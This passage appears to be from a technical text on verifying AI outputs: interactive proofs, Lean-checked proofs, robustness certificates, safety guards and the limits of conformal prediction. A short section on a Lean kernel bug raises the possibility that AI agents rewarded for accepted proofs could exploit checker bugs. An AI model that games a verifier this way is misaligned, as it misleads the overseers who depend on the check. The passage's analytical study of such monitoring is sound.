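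*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows where a soundness error comes from. A prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ, but can only guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy then holds no clue to its origin. A false claim therefore survives one round with a probability of one half, and 20 rounds with a probability of about one in a million.

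This probability comes from the verifier's random choices, so establishing it doesn't require a representative sample of cases. It holds for each wrong answer, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. A monitor that catches 90% of errors gives much weaker protection, because that rate is an average over the errors in a test, and the monitor may miss a particular error every time.

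Verifiability, however, is only an average over inputs. A model that proves 96% of its answers in tests may prove none on a new kind of input. The user will then get many rejections, but the verifier will be no easier to fool.

Suppose that a model answers 10% of questions wrongly, that $s$ is 1%, and that the verifier accepts 85% of all answers. Among 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and on average at most one of these gets through. The share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is therefore at most

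$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.01}{0.85} \approx 0.12\%,$$

or about one in 850. The verifier also rejects about 50 correct answers that the model failed to prove.

The 0.12% still depends on the model's error rate. If the model were given an unfamiliar kind of question and answered every one wrongly, the verifier would accept at most 1% of the answers, but all of those would be wrong. The remedy is to reduce $s$ by repeating the check. Three independent runs, each with fresh random questions, reduce it from 1% to one in a million. For the greatest common divisor, $s$ is zero, so every accepted answer is correct however often the model is wrong.

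Amit and colleagues tested the approach on this task, with a small language model of 6.3 million parameters and numbers up to 10,000. They tried two main ways of training it. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of accepted proofs, each of which here consists of the two numbers, their divisor and the witness. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model attempts its own proofs, and training strengthens whatever led to an accepted one. That method needs no records, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so the researchers started it off with transcript learning. They also tried adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the transcripts. On 1,000 new pairs of numbers, they found:

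| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With plain transcripts, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct. Even for the best model, about 65% of the rejected answers were correct. An accepted answer is certain to be correct in this experiment, but a rejection is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so the user needs a fallback.

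Finding common divisors doesn't require a neural network, because an ancient algorithm finds both the divisor and the witness. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to supply proofs with a modest loss of accuracy. Training can be slow, and the run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor. Each new task also needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model.

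Shu and colleagues gave ten much larger language models 100 harder tasks, each with a formal verifier. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of them on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. Many failures had little to do with the underlying problem. In eight of the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, Sol found the right method but still failed to complete the task. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed, so the scores do not measure how often such models can prove their answers in general. But a failed proof is a safe failure, because it leaves the user with no answer rather than a wrong one.

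### A theorem that a computer has checked

A recent example comes from mathematics. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force makes its speed grow without limit within a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote it out and verified it in 17 hours using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

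The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the proof. The check applies to the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how many of those messages contained mistakes or how often such agents produce false proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that the formal check also gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

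Someone who accepts the theorem on this basis still has to trust the checker. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several other kernels that programmers have written independently. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, the difference can expose a bug in either one.

In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for such a bug, which had allowed a malicious program to get any statement accepted as a theorem, including false ones. It came to light through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. According to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the file containing the disproof also passed a week-old version of the main independent checker. The two programs had different bugs, so the failures were independent in the ordinary sense, but a single file could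 exploit both. Multiplying two small failure probabilities therefore gives no protection against someone searching for an invalid proof that both checkers accept.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. In the comments on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), one reader relayed the view of better-informed colleagues that such bugs seem to matter only in proofs designed to exploit them. Another replied that an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might well find a way to do that. The worry is reasonable, since an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs gets the same reward whether it exploits a bug or proves the theorem. But anyone who doubts a proof can rerun it on corrected checkers at any time, which isn't possible with a past decision to send a patient home.

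The first reader thought a mistake in the formal statement was more likely than a bug. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement written in Lean, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. For the fluid equations, the Clay Mathematics Institute had asked for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* expresses all four in Lean. A and B assert that smooth solutions always exist, while C and D assert that they sometimes do not. OpenAI's proof establishes C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid. Someone who hears only that "the equations blow up" may wrongly assume that the proof covers a fluid with no outside force.

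A formal statement can also have flaws that are harder to see. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), Jason Rute warns that an AI-written proof may look believable because of something as simple as contradictory assumptions placed before the theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the checker would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Rute adds that this has been rare so far. A tool called comparator is meant to catch such tricks. After one of Anthropic's models proved a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the company ran the Lean version through comparator and also had two of its mathematicians examine the work.

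Programs are harder to specify than theorems. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used file-compression program, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. This guarantee is valuable, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, without making any file smaller.

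The theorem also does not cover files that came from elsewhere. A tester later found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the theorem. Readers discussed them under bumbledraven's (2026) post, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. One bug let an attacker stop the program from working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

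AI is making this kind of assurance much easier to produce. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing machine-checkable proofs was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. As proofs become easier to write, more of the remaining risk lies in deciding what to prove.

### Proving that a label is stable

Nobody knows how to state formally that a scan shows no tumour, but engineers can prove a weaker claim about the model's label for that scan. A robustness certificate guarantees that small changes to the scan would not change the label.

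A popular method, randomized smoothing, works with models of almost any size. The developers make many copies of the scan, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, and run the model on all of them. The system then reports the label that wins the vote. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far someone can alter the original scan without changing the winner. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label has a probability of at least $p$ on a noisy copy, with $p$ above one half, the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

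$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that $\sigma$ is 0.5, and that $p$ is 99%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33, the radius $R$ is about 1.16. Changing one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, so it can't affect the result. Brightening a whole 224-by-224-pixel image by 1% is a change of size 2.24, which the certificate does not cover.

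The developers can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If 688 copies all get the same label, they can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 99%, provided they used other copies beforehand to choose which label to test. Unlike the blood cells or the camera images used to calibrate uncertainty wrappers, these copies are independent, because a random number generator produces the noise. The certificate also requires no assumption about which patients the clinic sees. It is a guarantee about one input, but it covers only whether the label is stable, not whether it is correct.

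In medicine, stability can even be a bad sign. Imagine a faint shadow of 20 by 20 pixels, each differing from its surroundings by 5% of the brightness range. Adding it to a scan is a change of size

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.05^2} = 1.$$

If the model labels a scan "clear" with a certified radius of 1.16, it would still label the scan "clear" if this shadow were added anywhere in the image. If the shadow is a tumour, the certificate proves that the model would miss it. Developers who ask for a larger radius may therefore get a model that misses more faint tumours.

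The method also reduces accuracy, because the model has to classify very grainy images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images. They could calculate that figure only because people had labelled the test images. For a new image, the user gets the certificate without knowing whether the label is correct.

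### What verification tools can prove about a network

Other tools analyse the network's calculations directly and need no sampling. In many networks, each neuron either passes on its input (on) or outputs zero (off). Once the tool fixes which neurons are on and which are off, the network becomes a simple linear formula that the tool can solve. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Practical tools calculate the range of values each neuron can take, use these ranges to rule out most combinations at once, and examine the rest separately.

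In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used such a tool on a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, including the distance and direction of another aircraft and the speeds of both. For dozens of these networks, they proved that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed, the network never advises that the way is clear.

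This is the guarantee for every input that Burton considered infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. It was possible because the inputs are physical quantities, so "directly ahead and approaching" can be written as a set of inequalities. The guarantee covers each individual piece of advice in those situations, with no error rate.

The tools have since grown much more powerful, and entrants in a yearly competition have verified image classifiers with millions of parameters. But they mostly prove that a classifier's output stays the same when an image changes in ways a person would hardly notice, because no one can write a set of inequalities that defines "shows a pedestrian". Better tools can reduce the computing power needed to verify a larger network, but they can't supply that definition.

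### Guarding the action instead of the answer

A system can sometimes guarantee that an action is safe without knowing whether the model's output is correct. Engineers do this with a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001. A simple, verified controller serves as the fallback for a complex one, which may be a learned model. A guard lets the complex controller act only as long as the simple one could still take over afterwards and keep the system safe, whereas a monitor looks for errors.

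Consider a forklift truck driving towards a stack of boxes. Its learned controller may issue any command, and the verified fallback is to brake. The guard checks the situation every $T$ seconds. Let $d$ be the distance to the boxes, $v$ the truck's speed, $a$ its greatest possible acceleration and $b$ its guaranteed braking deceleration. The guard allows the next command only if

$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}.$$

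The first two terms are the farthest the truck can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. If the truck is moving at 3 metres per second, is checked every 0.1 seconds, accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the total is 2.71 metres. The guard therefore allows the command if the boxes are 2.8 metres away, but brakes the truck if they are 2.7 metres away.

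After any allowed command from the learned controller, the truck still has room to brake at the next check, when the guard decides again. The same argument applies to every later check, so the truck never hits the boxes. This holds even if the learned controller is wrong every time, though the truck will then stop often and get little done. Of the five kinds of claim described for the X-ray model, the guard supports the safe-action claim but not the correctness claim, and only for the hazard the engineers considered. For example, the truck may still drop its load when it brakes hard.

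The proof assumes that the guard has accurate information about the state of the world. If the distance sensor reads half a metre too high, the guard may allow full acceleration when the boxes are only 2.3 metres away. The truck then brakes at the next check and hits them at about 1.3 metres per second. Engineers who know that the sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre can add that margin to the rule. Even then, the guarantee no longer holds if the floor is wet and the brakes achieve less than $b$.

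The rule also doesn't protect the worker in Ståhl and Romani's example, who steps out from behind some boxes. At 3 metres per second, the truck needs 2.25 metres to stop, even if it starts braking immediately. If the worker appears 1.5 metres ahead, no controller can prevent the collision. To cover this hazard, the engineers would have to limit the truck's speed wherever someone might be hidden from view, and the guard would need reliable information about where those places are.

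A GP has something like a verified fallback, which is to keep investigating. But a guard would have to determine when waiting is still safe. That depends on whether the patient has a tumour and how fast it is growing, which the X-ray was supposed to reveal.

### Scans and street scenes

All of these methods need a formal description of what they are meant to guarantee. In their safety-case templates, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) insist more generally that engineers who replace the claim that a system has some property with the claim that it meets a list of requirements must also argue that the list captures the property. Mathematicians can judge whether a formal statement captures a theorem by reading it, but no one can write such a statement for a chest X-ray.

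A self-proving model needs a correct answer that depends only on the input, as the greatest common divisor depends only on the two numbers. An X-ray alone does not determine whether a patient has cancer, because some tumours are too small to show, and no verifier that looks only at the scan could find those. If the label means only "nothing abnormal is visible", the answer does depend on the image, but the definition then depends on what trained radiologists see, and nobody has turned that into a procedure simple enough to trust by itself. A learned monitor could imitate the radiologists, but it would reintroduce an average error rate.

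One way to narrow the gap is to describe how the images are formed. In 2021, Sydney Katz and colleagues studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a camera on its wing. They trained a second network to generate such images from the aircraft's position and heading, and connected it to the first. The combined network took physical quantities as inputs, so they could use verification tools on it. The resulting guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces an image of a wet runway reflecting the sun, the guarantee doesn't cover that case. Tests on samples are again needed to judge whether the generator is realistic enough.

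Partial checks are easier to find. The geometric check on Durand and colleagues' runway detector rejects runways with impossible shapes, which are certainly errors. It would accept a plausible shape in the wrong place, however, so acceptance proves much less than rejection. Similarly, a simple program could confirm that the prostate software had correctly calculated a tumour's length from its own tissue map, but if the map marked only half of the tumour, the program would confirm the wrong length.

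The two possible labels for an X-ray also differ in how easy they are to check. When the model refers a scan to a doctor, it can mark the suspicious spot, and the doctor can look there or order a more sensitive scan. The mark works somewhat like a witness, although a doctor is not a sound verifier and may misjudge it. A "clear" label has no spot to mark, so a radiologist would have to read the whole image to confirm it, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

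## Whether a statistical guarantee can hold for one case

Suppose an uncertainty wrapper attaches an error limit of 0.92% to the label "clear" on a patient's scan. Two engineers could agree on the data and the arithmetic but disagree about what the limit means for this patient. An engineer who favours error bounds for single outputs would tell the GP that this label has at most a 0.92% chance of being wrong. An engineer who assures only components would object that the limit applies to a group of scans that the developers chose, and that this scan may be far riskier than most of its group.

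Changes in the conditions of use could make any such number wrong. The disagreement remains even without such changes, so we assume from here on that the clinic's patients and equipment match the calibration data perfectly.

### What an average of 95% allows

The doctor in the example from Barber and colleagues, who gives each patient a range for the effect of a blood-pressure drug, can reach an average of 95% while failing some patients badly. The ranges may, for instance, always be right for nine tenths of the patients and right only half the time for the remaining tenth, since

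$$0.9 \times 100\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 95\%.$$

For a patient in the unlucky tenth, the doctor's range is as reliable as a coin toss, and nothing in the average reveals it.

To state the difference exactly, let $X$ be a patient's recorded features, $Y$ the outcome, and $C(X)$ the range or set of answers that a method calculates from earlier cases. The method has average coverage at level $1-\alpha$ if

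$$P\{Y \in C(X)\} \geq 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution } P,$$

and conditional coverage if

$$P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\} \geq 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and almost every } x.$$

A distribution here specifies how often each combination of features and outcome occurs. Both definitions are "distribution-free" because the guarantee must hold whatever the true distribution is. The probabilities also account for randomness in which earlier cases the method used. Conformal prediction provides average coverage, but the GP wants conditional coverage.

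Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, show how a sensible-looking method can achieve the required accuracy on average while failing in unusual cases. For example, if two unrelated quantities each follow a standard bell curve, the smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a disc with a radius of about 2.15. If a statistician uses the disc to predict the second quantity from the first, the prediction is right 97% of the time when the first quantity is 0. When the first quantity is beyond 2.15 in either direction, as it is in about 3% of cases, the disc contains no value of the second quantity, so the prediction always fails. Because the quantities are unrelated, the best prediction would be the same range in every case.

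There is a limit to how uneven the coverage can be. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that if average coverage is at least $1-\alpha$, then for any share $\delta$,

$$P\left\{p(X) \geq 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\delta}\right\} \geq 1-\delta,$$

where $p(x)$ is the coverage at input $x$. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 10%, at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. The doctor with the unlucky tenth sits exactly at this limit. For $\delta$ of 5% or less, the formula promises nothing, because all the failures could fall on one patient in twenty.

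The limit improves if coverage varies little from input to input. If the variance of $p(X)$ is 0.01, a second formula of Colombo's raises the guaranteed coverage for 90% of inputs from 50% to 65%. But someone has to estimate that variance. On a public dataset of crime rates in about 2,000 communities, Colombo's estimates run from 0.007 to 0.010. Each estimate uses local averages over about five similar communities. If coverage were exactly 95% everywhere, chance alone would give such averages a variance of about 0.0095, so the estimates can't show whether coverage is uneven. Even with a good estimate, the GP wouldn't know whether this patient is among the 90%.

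### Why no method can cover every input

Lei and Wasserman proved that no useful method has distribution-free conditional coverage when the features are continuous, as did Vovk (2012) in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. A method that had it would return ranges with infinite expected length at almost every input. Vovk also shows that a method with this coverage that predicts labels must include each possible label in its set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ at almost every input. At a level of 95%, the X-ray model would have to include "clear" and "needs attention" with a probability of at least 95% each, so the GP would get both answers at least 90% of the time, even for a scan that any radiologist could read at a glance.

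The proof uses the fact that a finite set of data is unlikely to include sufficiently rare cases. Suppose a family of scans almost identical to the patient's makes up one scan in 10 million. In one possible world, every scan in the family is clear. In another, every scan in the family shows disease, and all other scans are the same as in the first. Developers with 10,000 calibration scans have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of having collected even one scan from the family, so their data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds, and the method will return the same set of answers.

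In the world where the family is diseased, conditional coverage requires the set to include "needs attention" with a probability of at least 95%. The data hardly ever differ between the two worlds, so the probability must be at least 94.9% in the world where the scan is clear. A rarer family would shrink the remaining difference towards zero. The same argument applies to blood pressure, with any number in place of the label. The range must then usually include each of a fall of 10 mmHg, 1,000 mmHg and a million mmHg, so its expected length is infinite.

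A better method would not remove this limit, because information about the individual input is missing and no processing of the calibration data can supply it. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the same impossibility from the classical theory of hypothesis tests. It also shows that, among all methods whose average coverage holds for any exchangeable data, the one with the smallest prediction sets on average is always a form of conformal prediction.

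An exception arises when the same input recurs often. Vovk points out that a method can then use only the calibration cases with that input and still have plenty of data. This works for a record that contains only a patient's sex, smoking status and age band. It does not work for scans, because no clinic will ever collect a hundred patients with the same image, even though the number of possible digital images is finite. A wrapper avoids this problem because its quality factors, unlike whole images, do recur.

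A review article, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), names two further exceptions. A statistician may know the true distribution, or may assume one, as in Bayesian statistics. Either would rule out the strange family of scans in advance.

### Protecting every group above a certain size

No method can guarantee coverage for every patient, so Barber and colleagues ask whether one could guarantee it for every sizeable group. They require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whatever its members have in common.

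A crude way to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients is to demand 99.5% coverage on average. At most 0.5% of all patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same tenth, they make up only 5% of it. In general, guaranteeing coverage of $1-\alpha$ in every group with a share of at least $\delta$ in this way requires average coverage of $1-\alpha\delta$. The main theorem of Barber and colleagues is that no distribution-free method with the same guarantee does essentially better at keeping its ranges short.

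The requirement leads to such wide ranges because "any group" includes groups that no doctor would think of. If no two patients have the same record, some list of records picks out exactly the tenth of patients whose blood pressure responded most unusually. The method has to cover 95% of these patients too, so its ranges must include extreme responses.

How much this matters depends on the task. If the errors of a blood-pressure forecast follow a bell curve, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side and a 99.5% range extends 2.81, which makes it 43% wider. A doctor could probably still use the wider range. Protecting every group that makes up one in 1,000 patients would require 99.995% coverage on average, and a range more than twice as wide as the 95% range.

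The crude method also works for labels, but a set with one label can only grow by adding the other. The X-ray model mislabels 200 scans in 10,000, and 99.5% coverage allows 50 failures, so it must return both labels for at least 150 of the scans it would have mislabeled. This may affect only a few hundred patients if the model's confidence is unusually low on those scans, but it will affect about three quarters of all patients if its confidence is unrelated to its errors.

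### Groups that someone names in advance

Guarantees are much easier to obtain for groups with some medical meaning, which are what hospitals mostly care about. Vovk describes a predictor that fails for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both may object to calling 5% the probability of error. Calibrating separately for men and women guarantees each group an error probability of at most 5%, without any assumption about the distribution. A wrapper's decision tree applies the same idea by setting a separate error limit for each leaf.

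Calibrating each category separately takes a lot of data. A 95% threshold needs at least 19 cases in each category, and with fewer the method has to return every possible answer. Two sexes, two smoking statuses, ten age bands and five scanner types give 200 categories, which need at least 3,800 calibration cases even if the cases are spread evenly.

The categories also must not overlap, though real groups do. A hospital may want one guarantee for smokers and another for people over sixty, and many patients belong to both groups. Barber and colleagues offer a method that calculates a threshold for each group a patient belongs to and uses the largest. This provides the guarantee, but Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) object in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that the method can be impossible to compute and can produce ranges far wider than necessary.

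Their own method starts from another way of writing conditional coverage. A set has exactly 95% coverage at almost every input if and only if

$$E\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - 0.95)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } f.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 when the set contains the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $f$ gives each kind of patient a weight. If $f$ is 1 for everybody, the equation requires only that coverage be right on average across all patients. If $f$ is 1 for smokers and 0 for others, it requires the right coverage among smokers. Gibbs and colleagues require the equation to hold for a limited class of functions that the user chooses, instead of for every function.

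Instead of a single threshold for the scores, Gibbs and colleagues use one that depends on the chosen features. They fit it by quantile regression, which finds a formula that 95% of the scores stay below. The new patient takes part in the fit with a trial score for each possible answer, and the set keeps every answer whose score does not exceed the fitted threshold. Because the fit treats the new patient exactly like the calibration cases, the guarantee holds for any number of cases. For a collection $\mathcal{G}$ of named groups, which may overlap, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

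$$1-\alpha \;\leq\; P\{Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\} \;\leq\; 1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)},$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups, and the upper limit assumes scores without ties. With 10 groups and 10,000 cases, a group that makes up a tenth of the population has coverage between 95% and 96%. For a group of one in 100, the upper limit exceeds 100%. Its members still have their 95%, but the formula no longer rules out needlessly large sets.

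In one experiment, Gibbs and colleagues predicted ranges for communities' violent-crime rates, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true rate. Ordinary conformal prediction met this target on average but did not meet it when they weighted communities by the share of residents from particular racial groups. Their new method met it for all four groups they had named. They had asked for weaker guarantees across age and income, and the ranges missed the true rate too often for older communities and too rarely for rich ones. The method's own estimates predicted these deviations accurately, so a user would have known about them.

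A second experiment suggests that the groups need not appear in the records. The task was to identify, from a microscope image, which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Coverage under the ordinary method varied widely between laboratory experiments. A new image is not labelled with a known experiment, so Gibbs and colleagues trained a model to predict the experiment from the image and used its predictions as features. Coverage was then close to the target for every experiment and cell type. A hospital could perhaps protect patients scanned on an old detector in this way, if the detector leaves a recognisable trace in its images.

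Gibbs and colleagues found, however, that the sets grow as the class of functions grows, even if the added features are irrelevant to the outcome. Without further restrictions, a class with more features than calibration cases produces sets that contain every possible answer. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) raises the practical objection that users seldom know which class they need. The method has still spread to other tasks. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) applies it to language models, where average guarantees are taken over prompts.

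In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, a closely related idea for probabilities that came from computer science research on fairness. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each "clear" label is wrong. The model is calibrated if about 2% of the labels with an estimate of 2% turn out to be wrong. It is multicalibrated if this is also true, within a small tolerance, for smokers, women over sixty, and every other group in a large collection.

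Developers can achieve this by correcting the estimates repeatedly. They search for a group in which the labels with a given estimate are wrong noticeably more or less often than the estimate implies, and shift the estimate for those cases by the difference. Correcting an average gap of $\Delta$ for a share $w$ of all cases reduces the model's mean squared error by $w\Delta^2$. If every correction affects at least 1% of cases and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points, the error falls by at least 0.000025 each time. The error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so the process ends after at most 40,000 corrections, and usually far sooner.

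Christopher Jung and colleagues applied this approach to prediction sets in 2023, using a quantile regression that leaves out the new patient. Their guarantee has the advantage of applying to the particular calibration set a hospital has drawn, rather than to an average over possible sets. But in simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, the method's coverage fell clearly short of the target when the number of groups was 5% to 10% of the number of calibration cases.

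### Patients like this one

A GP who distrusts fixed categories might ask how often the model is wrong about similar patients. Barber and colleagues also consider this question, defining each group as everyone within some distance of a given patient. Whether this helps depends on how many features define the distance.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures the richness of a collection of groups. It is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For neighbourhoods based on $d$ features, it is $d+1$. If it reaches $2n+2$, where $n$ is the number of available cases, then protecting all the neighbourhoods is as hard as protecting arbitrary groups, and developers are back at 99.5%. A scan of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so the dimension is 50,177. This exceeds the limit of 20,002 for 10,000 scans, so neighbourhoods of scans that are similar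 pixel by pixel are useless here. With four features, such as age and three measures of image quality, the dimension is only 5 and a useful guarantee is possible, but "similar" then means similar in those four features.

Another approach builds the guarantee around one patient. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes how to weight calibration cases by their similarity to that patient. The resulting 95% guarantee holds for someone drawn at random from a neighbourhood of similar patients. A smaller neighbourhood makes the guarantee more specific to the patient but leaves fewer cases to support it. The calculation must also be redone for every patient.

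Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, accept that some neighbourhoods will have high error rates and limit how common these are. For example, their method can control the root mean square of the local error rates, which gives high rates more weight than a plain average does. If the root mean square is at most 5%, no more than 1% of neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 50% or higher, whereas a plain average of 5% would allow 10%. A patient may still be in that 1%. The guarantee is exact and needs no assumption about the distribution. In their experiments, where ordinary conformal prediction already gave even coverage, their method's prediction sets were hardly larger.

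To get from the neighbourhood to the patient, statisticians have to assume something about how outcomes vary between similar cases. The usual assumption is smoothness, meaning that the chances of each outcome change only gradually as the features change. Lei and Wasserman show that coverage at each input then approaches the target as data accumulate, if the neighbourhoods shrink at the right speed. The approach can be very slow. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the error in the coverage shrinks in proportion to

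$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{s/(2s+d)},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $s$ describes how smooth the relationship is. With $s=1$ and one feature, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, if one ignores the logarithm. With ten features it takes about 4,000 times as much.

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) sorts the many methods of this kind into those that estimate the spread of outcomes for each input and those that weight nearby cases. It notes that the field had lacked a clear account of when and why these methods succeed as the data grows without limit, and proposes one. But no hospital has unlimited data, and smoothness is a doubtful assumption for X-rays, because a faint shadow that barely changes the pixels can be the only difference between a healthy patient's scan and a sick one's.

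A stronger assumption can give exact conditional coverage with little data. Tibshirani and colleagues use the textbook example of a linear model, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus bell-shaped noise with the same spread for everyone. The standard range for a patient with features $x$ is

$$x^{\mathsf T}\hat\beta \;\pm\; t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1 + x^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{X}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{X})^{-1}x}.$$

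Here $\hat\beta$ contains the estimated weights, $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated spread of the noise, $\mathbf{X}$ contains the features of the earlier patients, and $t$ is a number from a statistical table. The square root is larger for unusual patients, about whom the data are less informative. If the model is true, the range has exactly a 95% probability of being right at every $x$, including values that nobody has observed.

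This is what the engineer with the 0.92% limit would need, and it shows that a guarantee for a single input is logically possible. The engineer who assures only components objects that the guarantee comes from the assumption. If the drug works differently in very old patients, the formula gives them wrong ranges with high stated confidence, and the data may include too few of these patients to reveal the error. Engineers rely on assumptions elsewhere, such as the braking power of a forklift truck, but they can test the brakes. A family of exceptional scans is, by definition, too rare to show up in a test. Nobody has a credible equation linking the pixels of an X-ray to the presence of a tumour, either.

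### Which group counts

So any guarantee without such assumptions is about a group, and the patient belongs to many groups. Suppose she is a 64-year-old smoker whose scan came from a mobile unit. The calibration data contain the following "clear" labels:

| Group | "Clear" labels | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 8,000 | 40 | 0.5% | 0.65% |
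| Women over 60 | 2,000 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Smokers over 60 | 900 | 18 | 2% | 3% |
| Women over 60 who smoke, scanned in the mobile unit | 12 | 0 | 0% | 22% |

Every row is correct and describes her. Her risk seems below average if the GP thinks of her as a woman over 60, and four times the average if the GP thinks of her as a smoker over 60. The last row fits her best, but its 12 cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 22%.

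Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice rules out the last row, but it does not choose between women over 60 and smokers over 60, because neither group contains the other. More data would make statistics for women over 60 who smoke more reliable. But the patient also has a family history, a job and a particular build, and with enough details she is the only member of her group. The error rate in a group of one is either 0% or 100%, and the GP would need the correct diagnosis to know which.

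The problem arises for people who define probability as a frequency in a group, but Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the other main interpretations have versions of it as well. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for example, still has to say which evidence the belief should rest on. Hájek thinks the interpretations that avoid the problem do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide anyone's actions. He proposes treating every probability as conditional from the start. The patient then has one risk given that she is a woman over 60 and another given that she is a smoker over 60, but no risk that is independent of such conditions. Hájek concedes that this does not settle which risk the GP should act on.

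The statistician Philip Dawid is similarly cautious in *On Individual Risk* (2017), where he finds the concept of individual risk elusive on every interpretation, though still useful in practice. Some of the approaches he considers start from groups and derive a risk for the individual, while others start with individual probabilities and test them against groups. A weather forecaster works in the second way, by giving a new probability of rain each day. No one can check the probability for a single day, only whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

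The engineer who assures only components is right about what has been proved, because another set of quality factors would have put the same scan in another leaf with another limit. But the engineer's own figure describes everyone who meets the conditions of use. That group is just as much a human choice as the leaf, and it is usually less like the patient. If the leaf has enough data and separates easy scans from hard ones, its limit is more informative than the engineer's figure. Whether the GP may rely on that limit for this patient depends on what evidence about a group can justify believing about one of its members.

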